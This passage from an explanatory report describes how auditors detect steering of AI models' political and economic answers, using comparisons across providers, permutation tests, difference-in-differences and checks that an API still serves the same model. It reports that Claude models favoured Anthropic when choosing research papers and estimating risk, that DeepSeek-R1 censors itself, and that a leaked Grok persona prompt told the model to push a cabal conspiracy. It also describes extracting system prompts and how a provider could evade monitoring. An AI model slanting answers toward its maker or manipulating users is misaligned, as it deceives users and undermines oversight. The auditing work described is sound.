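| United States | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's service | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, Amazon | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0 |
| Meta | Meta AI chatbot | 0.052 | 0.027 | +2.75 |
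| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0 |

The judge in the table is GPT-5.2. A second judge, from Google, gave nearly the same gaps for the two targets that stood out (+7 and +2.5).

The American questions serve as controls. If DeepSeek-R1 just had an unusual style, or were a weaker model, its answers should have looked odd on American politics too. They didn't, so the cause has something to do with China. There are still several possible causes, including the Chinese text in the training data.

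Finke and Casper provide some support for the Meta result. They found no favouritism towards Meta in three Llama models, including Llama 4 Maverick, and they tested all three through an API. If both studies are right, whatever set the chatbot's answers apart was added in Meta's product and was not in the released model.

### Two deployments of one model

A difference between the answers from DeepSeek's service and Amazon's is better evidence of intervention than a difference between DeepSeek's and Mistral's. DeepSeek and Mistral chose different training text, designed their models differently and hired different people to rate answers, and any of this could make their models disagree about China. Two deployments of the same weights share that history, so if their answers differ, somebody must have changed one of them afterwards, such as by adding a system prompt or a filter, or by training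 it further.

The gap alone doesn't show which copy was altered, since Amazon could also have changed the model's behaviour. It also doesn't show the reason for the change, because a company may be obeying a law or blocking a whole subject to avoid trouble.

The inference also depends on the two copies having the same weights, which a shared name does not guarantee. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They sampled answers from each service and from the weights Meta had released, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The test rejected this for 11 of the 31 services. Hosts may, for example, compress a model to save money, and they need not tell their customers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to unofficial resellers and found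 that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's own models on mathematics and science questions.

An auditor can check whether two copies differ for reasons unrelated to policy by running the test on control questions first. If the copies differ on arithmetic as well as on the minimum wage, they are probably different models or differently compressed ones. If they differ only on the minimum wage, a cost-saving measure such as compression is unlikely to explain it. Matching answers on the controls don't prove that the weights are identical, because the test covers only the questions the auditor asked.

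Arbabi and Kerschbaum found nothing unusual in the copy of DeepSeek on Amazon's platform, but Naseh and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 censors itself even when people run the released weights on their own machines. They collected about 10,030 English questions to which the model responded with a refusal or, far more often, a stock statement of the Chinese government's position. Because they kept only questions that triggered these responses, the collection shows that the behaviour exists but not how common it is. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's 100 questions may have triggered it less often, or Amazon's copy may have been set up differently, but neither paper establishes why the findings differ.

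Different answers from copies of the same model on one subject are good evidence that someone intervened in a deployment. But matching answers don't rule out steering by the developer, because every copy of the weights includes whatever was trained into them. If the hypothetical developer had used post-training to make its model sceptical of minimum wages, every unaltered copy would give similarly sceptical answers, and only a comparison with other companies' models could reveal the steering.

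Auditors can make fewer such comparisons when a company keeps its model's weights private. They can still compare the chat app with the API, or the developer's API with a cloud platform that resells the model. But apps and APIs differ for many reasons unrelated to politics, so an auditor would have to show that the answers differ more on the minimum wage than on comparable questions.

### A model steered on purpose

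A negative result is informative only if the test can detect steering when it is present. To check this, Arbabi and Kerschbaum steered four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as positive controls. They fine-tuned the copies on answers from DeepSeek's own service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek supplying 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers. By both scores, the copies deviated more from the baselines on the Chinese questions as DeepSeek's share rose, and the deviation was detectable after one pass through the training data.

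This is reassuring about blunt steering, but DeepSeek's answers on China include refusals and official slogans, which are about the easiest things for such a test to detect. The experiment also had no copy trained only on Claude's answers, which would have shown how much deviation fine-tuning produces by itself.

A positive control for economic policy would need much weaker steering. The auditor could instruct an open model to stress the risks to small employers, as in the minimum-wage example, and then try weaker versions of that instruction. A negative result could then rule out only steering at least as strong as the weakest version the test detects.

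### Six models on Swedish politics

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), from Chalmers University of Technology and its partners, also compared models from different companies. Before the Swedish election of September 2026, the researchers had six models write essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts on 107 political proposals. They used 77 kinds of writing task and three framings (neutral, for and against), for a total of about 148,000 requests. A judge model scored each text from +2 (only arguments for the proposal) to −2 (only arguments against), and the researchers averaged the scores of each model's neutrally framed texts on each proposal. They had not yet finished checking the judge's scores against human coders.

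Which model differed most from the others depends on the measure. Grok ranked the proposals in the most unusual order, as its scores had the lowest average correlation with those of the other models (0.63, against 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest). But GPT had the largest average distance from the others, at 0.43 points, compared with 0.35 for Grok, because it wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. An auditor who looked only at distance would therefore have suspected steering in GPT, the most even-handed model.

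Grok differed most from the other five models on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83.

Part of this may come from Grok's tendency to agree with proposals. It wrote texts that were purely in favour on 50 proposals, more than any other model. Most of the proposals on which Bruinsma and colleagues describe it as standing out were conservative, so agreement alone would raise its scores on those. But Grok was less favourable than its competitors to a third legal gender, which a tendency to agree can't explain, so it does seem to be more conservative than they are on some subjects.

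Sixteen of the proposals were about the economy, taxes and labour, including a wealth tax, a bank tax and a lower corporate tax. None of these sixteen is among the nine proposals that Bruinsma and colleagues discuss as showing the gap. The study therefore gives no particular reason to suspect xAI of steering Grok on economic policy.

In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release from Chalmers University of Technology, study co-author Moa Johansson links the results to Elon Musk's statement that he wants Grok to be closer to his own views. She may be right, but the study didn't test that link. The paper warns that such patterns may come from safety policies, system instructions, training data or post-training. The researchers also sent their requests through an API, so they didn't test any instructions that apply only in Grok's own app.

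### Designing the economic version

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit comparing how models treat economic policies in which their developer has a stake with how they treat similar policies in which it has none. Chupilkin tested several companies' models on economic policy but did not sort the policies by who would gain from them. Finke and Casper come closest. Two of their 25 prompts ask whether a news story is a reason to regulate the company more and what policies regulators should adopt, but their main estimates pool these with prompts on other matters, such as whether the journalist was fair.

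Their design would carry over well. Each model discussed equal numbers of stories about its own maker and about other companies, and the researchers then fitted this equation:

score = overall average + model + story + judge + prompt + θ × (own maker or not)

The model term absorbs the fact that some models are kinder to everyone, and the story term the fact that some scandals are worse than others. What is left, θ, is the extra kindness a model shows its own maker. For economic policy, the auditor would replace the stories with policy questions and match each question that touches a developer's interests with a control question about a similar policy in another industry. The pairs might look like this:

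| Question with a stake | Developers affected | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| Should courts break up a company that dominates online search? | Google would lose, and rivals such as OpenAI could gain | Should courts break up a company that dominates meatpacking? |
| Should governments tax the revenue of large digital platforms? | Google and Meta would pay | Should governments tax the revenue of large banks? |
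| Should the United States let companies export advanced AI chips to China? | DeepSeek and Alibaba would gain, and American developers could face stronger competition | Should the United States let companies export advanced aircraft engines to China? |
| Should AI developers pay for the copyrighted text they train on? | All developers would pay | Should streaming services pay musicians more? |

The controls remove a model's general views. A model that dislikes all taxes will oppose the bank tax as well as the platform tax, and that is no sign of self-interest. The auditor would calculate:

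excess = (target − baselines on stake questions) − (target − baselines on control questions)

Suppose answers are scored from −2 (against the policy) to +2 (for it). On the stake questions the target averages −0.6 and the baselines +0.2, a gap of −0.8. On the controls the target averages −0.1 and the baselines +0.1, a gap of −0.2. The excess is the difference between these gaps, −0.6, so three quarters of the gap on the stake questions is specific to policies that affect the target's maker.

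The most convincing evidence would be a bias that changes direction with the developer's interests. Suppose Google's models were less willing than average to support breaking up a search company, OpenAI's were more willing, and the two agreed about breaking up a meatpacking company. A difference in general ideology would then be an unlikely explanation. One pair of questions could still produce this pattern by luck, so the auditor would need dozens of pairs, chosen in advance. The auditor should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole pairs, because asking the same question a hundred times doesn't test another policy.

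The hypothetical developer has only a modest stake in the minimum wage, so the auditor would start from a suspicion of steering rather than a clear motive. The auditor would pair questions about wage floors with control questions about subjects such as paid leave or rent control. An instruction that mentions only wage floors should not change the answers to the control questions. If the developer had made its model more sceptical of all labour regulation, those answers would shift too and hide part of the effect, so it helps to include some control questions on less closely related subjects.

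In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) ask one model the same question several times, changing only the name of a company, so they don't need to compare it with competing models. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. The researchers accept that the company's name could lead a model to answer a slightly different question, about that company's prospects.

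Another test is closer to what an economic auditor would worry about. A user with an interesting job has a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. One well-known paper argues that employees can make a dull job more meaningful. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. A model could slant its selection and summaries of research on the minimum wage or antitrust in the same way, while citing only real studies.

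Name swaps work for policy questions about particular companies, such as a merger, a fine or a subsidy for a data centre, but not for general policies like a minimum wage, which have no company name to swap. They can show that a model favours its maker, but not that the maker intended it. Betley and colleagues attribute the effect to the model's own values and do not claim that Anthropic intended it.

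### Where comparison misleads

The result of any comparison depends on which competitors it includes. Arbabi and Kerschbaum acknowledge that most of their baselines were Western and that including Chinese models could have changed the outcome. If enough of the baselines had resembled DeepSeek, Claude might have been the one that deviated on China. On economic policy, an auditor who wanted to embarrass a company could choose baselines that all lean the opposite way from its model.

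Arbabi and Kerschbaum suggest treating every model in the pool as the target in turn. On the Chinese questions, only DeepSeek's own service deviated significantly. On the American questions, where nobody suspected anything, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's chatbot both deviated significantly by the embedding score, Claude with a p-value of about 0.00000003. The judge models flagged neither. The tiny p-value means that Claude's answers really were different, but it doesn't show why. Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute the result to quirks of style or topic, and they recommend embeddings as a cheap first screen and the judge's ratings as confirmation.

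That advice works for censorship because a judge model can recognise a refusal. It helps less with the minimum wage, where the suspicious answers may be accurate and polite. The judge would have to rate which way an answer leans and what it emphasises, which judge models do less reliably.

These checks also can't reveal a tilt that every company's models share. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to estimate salaries for AI jobs and for closely matched jobs outside AI, then compared the estimates with US government wage records. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. Every model tilted towards AI, by 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points. An auditor who took the average of the 11 as the norm would have concluded that the least tilted model was biased against AI. The wage records revealed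 the shared error, but most economic policy questions have no such record to check against.

This matters most for policies in which AI companies share an interest. Rules requiring payment for copyrighted training text, or imposing strict liability for AI harms, would cost all of them money. If every developer had steered its model against such rules, or if every model had learned the industry's view from web text, a comparison between developers would show no difference. Controls from other industries help somewhat, since answers that favored royalties for musicians but not for authors would look inconsistent. But the two policies differ in substance, which might justify treating them differently.

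A model can also stand out without any decision by its developer. DeepSeek's service gave somewhat unusual answers to the questions about censorship at Meta, a company it has no obvious reason to protect. Perhaps the word "censorship" alone triggered them. A model can also become the outlier without changing. If five companies retrain their models to be more favourable to minimum wages, the sixth company's model will seem sceptical by comparison. An outsider who has only today's answers can't tell whether this happened or whether the sixth company changed its model and the others did nothing.

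## Comparing the same service before and after a change

An outsider who has saved a service's earlier answers can tell whether that service changed or its competitors did. Two versions of one chatbot a day apart also have far more in common than two companies' models. If the hypothetical developer adds an instruction about the minimum wage to its app on a Tuesday, the app's answers on that topic will change between Monday and Wednesday, but little else about the app will. Chatbots seldom answer a question the same way twice, so the outsider must show that Wednesday's answers differ from Monday's by more than Monday's differ from each other.

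### A test for any change

Levin and colleagues designed a statistical test called Prompt Detective to help the owner of a system prompt find out whether somebody else was using it without permission. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to look for ideological steering in a single service over time. It needs only black-box access and works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions on a topic and asks each one k times. After the suspected change, the auditor asks each question k times again.
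2. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers.
3. The auditor averages the lists in each batch and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 minus their cosine distance.
4. For each question, the auditor mixes the 2k answers together, deals them at random into two new batches of k, and calculates the similarity again. The auditor repeats this shuffle many times.
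5. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a similarity as low as the real one, or lower.

If nothing has changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any random one. Suppose the real similarity is 0.95, and only 12 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.95 or less. The p-value is then 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor concludes that something changed. Shuffling separately within each question keeps the same mix of questions in both batches.

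Kröger and Barkett simulated all the changes they tested. They collected one batch of answers under a neutral system prompt and another under an altered one. As controls, they compared batches collected under identical prompts. Each experiment used five questions written by GPT-4o.

In the religious experiment, the altered prompts gave the model a faith or worldview, for example by telling it that it was a Christian who believed the Bible was true. In the political experiment, they made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory but told it to show this only indirectly. The questions in that experiment covered general subjects, such as the government's role in addressing economic inequality, and never mentioned the theories.

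For the third experiment, Kröger and Barkett rewrote xAI's published system prompt for Grok 4 to favour Judeo-Christian ethics and limited government. xAI did not write or deploy this version. They could not test the biased prompt behind a real incident with Grok 3 because it never became public.

| Experiment | Model | Changes detected | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
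| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theories | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Rewritten Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Altogether, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 controls (2.6%). The political results are the most encouraging because the test detected a hidden sympathy from answers on other subjects.

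A real audit would be harder than Kröger and Barkett's tests. They simulated each change immediately, so nothing else about the service had time to change. Their prompts also gave the model a whole worldview, which is a much stronger intervention than one sentence about small employers. The 37 detections for Grok all come from a single rewritten prompt, and none of the five questions in that experiment was about economic policy.

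### Why a detected change may mean nothing

The test's main flaw is that it reacts to almost any change. Kröger and Barkett report Levin and colleagues' finding that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable difference. Correcting a spelling mistake could therefore produce the same positive result as adding an instruction about wages. Collecting more answers makes this worse, since a larger sample lets the test detect even smaller differences.

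The test also doesn't show which way the answers moved, and neither does the embedding score that Arbabi and Kerschbaum used to compare companies.

Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing a model's answers with the positions of political parties, but they think existing methods are too expensive to run often and may miss subtle changes of emphasis. One compromise is to run the cheaper permutation test often and score the saved answers for political direction only when it detects a change.

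### Subtracting ordinary change with control questions

A better design, called difference-in-differences, measures the direction of a shift and accounts for ordinary change. Economists studying minimum wages use it to compare the change in employment where the wage rose with the change where it did not. An auditor can use it to compare the shift in an AI service's economic answers with the shift in its answers to control questions.

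Suppose a judge model scores every answer from −1 (left-wing) to +1 (right-wing). The control questions are about contested subjects outside economics, such as policing and immigration. The auditor gets these averages:

| | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic questions | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
| Control questions | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.10 |

excess shift = (0.10 − (−0.20)) − (−0.05 − (−0.15)) = 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

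The service's answers moved to the right in general, but its economic answers moved 0.20 further than the controls. An auditor who looked only at the economic answers would have overstated the effect by half.

The calculation assumes that the economic answers would have moved as much as the controls if nobody had intervened. The auditor can't test this directly, but can collect several rounds of answers before any change and see whether the two groups usually move together. If the economic answers were already drifting to the right, the excess shift may just continue that drift.

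The auditor should also calculate a margin of error by resampling whole questions, as in comparisons between companies. If each group has 40 questions and the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, the 95% interval around the excess of 0.20 runs from about 0.02 to 0.38. This interval barely excludes zero, and detecting smaller effects requires much larger samples.

Real events can also violate the assumption. If a major study of minimum wages is published between the two rounds, a model with web search may change its answers to the economic questions but not to the controls. The auditor can check for this by doing the same calculation for competing services. If their economic answers moved 0.05 further than their controls over the same period, the excess specific to the target falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

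Steering can also change the answers to the control questions, which can hide part of the effect, especially if the developer retrains the model. Gao and colleagues, who tested commercial copies of Llama models, also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the difference in its Wikipedia text more than half the time, even after a single pass through the code. This shows that training on one subject can change a model's output on another, though it doesn't show that the model's politics shifted.

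An excess shift is evidence that something changed the economic answers in particular. The change could still be a side effect, for example of adding financial news to the training data.

### False alarms from repeated testing

An outsider who doesn't know when a change might come has to keep testing. Suppose they monitor 20 economic topics and test each one weekly for a year, treating any p-value below 0.05 as an alarm. Even if the service never changes, they should expect:

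20 topics × 52 weeks × 0.05 = 52 false alarms

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first week is 64%. Anyone who published the most dramatic alarm of the year without mentioning the other 1,039 tests could make a false alarm look like convincing evidence of a change. Kröger and Barkett simulated only one comparison at a time and acknowledge that continuous monitoring would raise this problem.

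The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here 0.05 / 1,040 is about 0.00005, which keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to at most 5% but makes the test less likely to detect mild steering. The auditor needs about 21,000 shuffles to get a p-value that small. In the published version of the algorithm, the p-value is zero if no shuffle produces a difference as large as the real split does, so it would fall below any threshold however few shuffles the auditor ran. Counting the real split as one of the shuffles fixes this.

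When a test raises an alarm, the auditor could also repeat it with new answers, which would leave about 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year. The "before" answers have to be new too, because an unusual first batch would cause the same false alarm in the second test. The auditor can't collect more "before" answers after a change, so should keep a spare batch from the start.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, offer a test that the auditor can check as often as they like. It treats evidence as winnings. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on being able to tell the old version's answers from the new version's. A scoring program first rates each answer between 0 and 1 for the behaviour of interest. For each question, the stake is then multiplied as follows:

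new stake = old stake × [1 + f(old version's score) − f(new version's score)] / e^ε

Here f is a small neural network that has learned from earlier rounds which scores are typical of each version, and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the real change is within that tolerance, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor with 20 topics could raise an alarm only when the stake on one of them reaches 400, which keeps the chance of a false alarm across all 20 to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

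Richter and colleagues tried the method on toxic language. They fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training and compared versions from ten stages of the fine-tuning with the originals. For Llama 3, the test detected almost 80% of the changes even in the versions closest to the original, and raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of trials on unchanged models. For economic policy, the auditor would replace the toxicity score with a score for political lean. The tolerance also helps with typing errors, since correcting one is unlikely to move a lean score by much. The method has not been shown to work on mild changes of emphasis, which are harder to score than toxicity.

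### Collecting answers before anyone suspects a change

All these methods depend on answers saved beforehand. The largest published example is *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), an MIT-led study that put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. It collected more than 16 million answers, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025). The project cost about $33,500, plus $11,300 in free credits from OpenAI and Google.

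The 12,000 questions came from 573 originals, each asked in 22 ways. Some versions added a detail about the user ("I am a Democrat"), and others an instruction ("Explain your reasoning"). The researchers sorted the originals by whether a good answer should change over time:

- 158 had answers that the campaign should not affect, such as how the election process works. This group also included questions about 17 political issues as they stood before 2024, among them the economy, unemployment and healthcare.
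- 415 had answers that events might change, such as which candidate voters trusted most on an issue.

A further 32 questions had nothing to do with the election and came from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

This structure suits a difference-in-differences analysis, with the questions about the economy as the target and those about the election process as controls. Cen and colleagues did not do that analysis, but they released all the answers, so others can do it. They instead used embeddings to track how far each day's answers were from the average for the whole period. Like the permutation test, this method shows when answers changed but not in which political direction.

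Several models changed abruptly and stayed changed. GPT-4o changed on October 2, when OpenAI moved the name "gpt-4o" from its May snapshot to its August one. Other changes have no known cause. On September 3, several models from OpenAI and Anthropic shifted, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the researchers were querying a fixed snapshot of it. A typical reply to a question about the vote had begun by saying that an accurate prediction was not possible, but after that date it began with an apology.

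Two competing companies would be unlikely to change their models on the same day. The Perplexity model in the study also switched versions on September 3, so one possible explanation is a change in the researchers' own software, though they do not suggest this. An auditor watching only Claude might have blamed Anthropic for the change.

The answers also varied from day to day for no apparent reason, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. The size of this variation differed between models, which is a reason to measure it separately for each service.

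Cen and colleagues used only APIs because the chat apps limited the number of questions and adapted to earlier chats. To avoid this adaptation, they would have had to create new accounts every day.

Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that such studies should become a regular part of every American election. In September 2026, MIT researchers were leading a new project to document what major AI systems say about elections, according to MIT News' *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Economic policy has no equivalent fixed date, so researchers would have to record answers on wages or taxes continuously.

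### Other things that change at the same time

A new generation of a model has new training text, new post-training and often a new style, so a shift in its economic answers could have many causes. Control questions remove the general part of the shift but can't show how much of the rest is deliberate. An unannounced change within one generation is easier to interpret.

Companies also retire old snapshots. Outsiders can then no longer ask the old version new questions, so auditors can compare only the answers they have already collected. They therefore benefit from asking about far more topics than the ones where anyone currently suspects steering. If the company publishes its system prompts and the model is still available, an outsider can instead run the model with the old prompts, as the New York Times did with Grok.

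Hosting companies sometimes serve a different model under an old model's name. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected a change and then found the redirect in the company's public changelog.

Live search brings in new pages every day. In Cen and colleagues' data, the answers from GPT-4o with web search shifted abruptly around October 11, 2024, while those from GPT-4o without it did not. The auditor can switch search off where the service allows it. Otherwise, they should save the pages each answer cites, to see whether the sources changed or the model used them differently.

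Companies often release a change to a small share of users before everyone gets it. During the rollout, two auditors can ask the same question on the same day and get answers from different versions. The average answer also shifts less than the affected answers do. If a new instruction moves answers by 0.50 but reaches only 16% of requests, the average moves by 0.08. Infrastructure faults can also affect only some requests. In 2025, faults at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. An auditor should use several accounts and look for a small cluster of unusual answers as well as a shift in the average.

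### Memory and the Princeton audit

Apps like ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, so if an auditor asks about the minimum wage every week from the same account, the questions themselves may gradually change the answers.

Researchers at Princeton measured the effect of ChatGPT's memory in real accounts just before the 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes the audit, which ran from October 31 to November 3 with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. The participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their accounts. Most questions were about candidates, voting or local news, but one was about how the tariffs had affected the country.

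The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing which answers had used memory. The researchers then calculated:

memory effect = average gap in slant between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers in the same setting

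The subtraction removes the differences that occur whenever ChatGPT answers a question twice. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05).

The average differences are small, but individual answers could differ a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race. One answer without memory scored 0, while one with memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote made such a recommendation. Most of the difference seems to have come from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial difference in sources or tone. The results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change.

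The movement towards the user's own side goes in opposite directions for Democrats and Republicans, so it is not developer steering in the sense used here, but it can still mislead an auditor. In a balanced group of users, these movements may largely cancel out, so the average lean would hardly change even if a company made its memory feature much stronger. In a single auditor's account, the same change could look like steering.

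Switching memory off removes most of this problem, but perhaps not all of it. The Princeton researchers note that models can often still access the user's full name and approximate location. To keep rounds comparable, an auditor should use the same accounts each time, with memory off and no other conversations in them.

### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

Before asking why economic answers changed, an auditor can check whether the model itself is still the same. The test that Gao and colleagues used to compare hosted copies of Llama also works over time, with the service's own earlier answers as the reference. It lines up two answers to the same question and counts the positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. It then calculates:

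distance = average match among old answers + average match among new answers − 2 × average match between old and new

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should match a new one about as often as it matches another old one, and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose pairs of old answers match at 30% of positions, pairs of new answers also match at 30%, and pairs with one old and one new answer match at 24%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − (2 × 0.24) = 0.12. Repeated shuffling, as in Prompt Detective, shows whether a distance that large could be due to chance.

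Gao and colleagues altered models in ways such as compressing them or adding a hidden watermark to their text. The test detected these alterations with a median success rate of 77.4%, using about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. Each of their audits of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

The test was less successful in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), where it detected compression of a smaller model less than 20% of the time. Two services running the same model on different software could also produce quite different text, which can lead to false accusations. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related method that checks how a service's answers rank among about 100 answers from a reference copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. Outside auditors can't use it on models like ChatGPT and Claude, whose weights are private.

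*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method cheap enough for continuous monitoring. The researchers sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to possible first words of its reply. Most changes to a model alter these probabilities slightly, whatever the subject of the change. In trials on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. But only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, reveal the probabilities.

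They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. One was to Grok 4, and none were to the 19 services run by OpenAI. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The method can't distinguish a retrained model from new hardware, so the change to Grok 4 is not evidence that xAI altered the model's politics.

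For services that hide the probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts where two words are almost equally likely to begin the answer. An unchanged model keeps producing both over repeated requests, while even a small change usually leaves only one. They monitored 53 services this way for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight.

A company that wanted to hide a change could recognise these short, unusual prompts and keep its replies to them constant. It could also make them more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of output from its GPT-4.1 models when they were accessed through OpenRouter, but not through OpenAI's own API. Chauvin and colleagues had been requesting one token at a time. They do not say that OpenAI made the change to obstruct monitoring.

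These tests could also miss a steering instruction that the developer made no effort to hide. If the hypothetical developer's software added its sentence about small employers only when a user mentioned wages, the reply to "x" would stay the same. The auditor therefore needs to include questions about the minimum wage in the regular checks.

When a cheap test finds a change, it is mainly useful for dating that change. The auditor can then compare the saved economic and control answers from just before and just after that date, which leaves less time for other things to have changed. Some of these dates may already be public. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system that continuously monitors AI services and uses a website to publish the changes it detects.

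## Reading and re-running system prompts

Once an auditor knows roughly when a service changed, the most direct way to find out why is to read its system prompts from before and after that date. If the hypothetical developer had put its sentence about small employers in the prompt, anyone who obtained the text would see it. They could then run the model with and without the sentence to measure its effect on answers about the minimum wage, though both steps require the real prompt.

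### How system prompts become public

Some companies publish their system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its Claude apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in November 2025 that xAI also published its prompts, while OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai published none for their leading models. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison, who tracks system prompts on his weblog, called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat apps.

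xAI's collection is still on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but it is out of date. xAI last updated it on November 18, 2025, although the company was still updating other projects on the site in September 2026. It has released new models since then, including Grok 4.7, so outsiders can't tell from the published record whether Grok's prompts changed in 2026.

Regulators may see more than the public does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to include the system prompt in the report they send to the EU's AI Office on each model.

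Other prompts leak, as when Grok's website exposed the prompts for several of its personas, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One instructed the model to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world. Because the text came from the company's own website, the model did not invent it, but it could be a draft or an old version.

Users can also get some models to repeat their system prompts, sometimes just by asking. These responses are the least reliable source, because a language model can write a plausible set of instructions whether or not it has any. It may also garble the real ones, or mix them with text from its training data or a web search.

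Real system prompts can contain very narrow instructions. In April 2026 Willison quoted an instruction from the prompt for OpenAI's coding tool Codex that told GPT-5.5 never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An instruction about wage floors would be no more specific.

### Checking whether a prompt is genuine

One way to check whether an extracted prompt is real is to extract it several times. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison tried a few ways of extracting its instructions and got the same text each time, so he concluded that it was probably real. Invented text would be more likely to vary. But matching copies don't show that the text is complete, since the model might leave out the same passage every time.

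Outsiders can also look for information that the model could only have got from a prompt. In August 2025 GPT-5 gave Willison the correct date through the API, although he hadn't supplied it. A model can't learn today's date in training, so OpenAI must have been adding text to his request. Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like this text, which set "oververbosity" to 3. When Willison asked GPT-5 about its oververbosity, it answered about 3 out of 10. A match on such an odd term is good evidence, but Willison still regarded the text as unconfirmed.

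Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a developer is deliberately hiding a system prompt, or whether a prompt they extract is the real one. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the version of Grok on xAI's $300-a-month plan, would not reveal its prompt. Willison first described this as a deliberate restriction, then added that it might be a display fault. Someone else got a prompt out of the model, but Willison pointed out that the model might have found ordinary Grok 4's prompt in a search.

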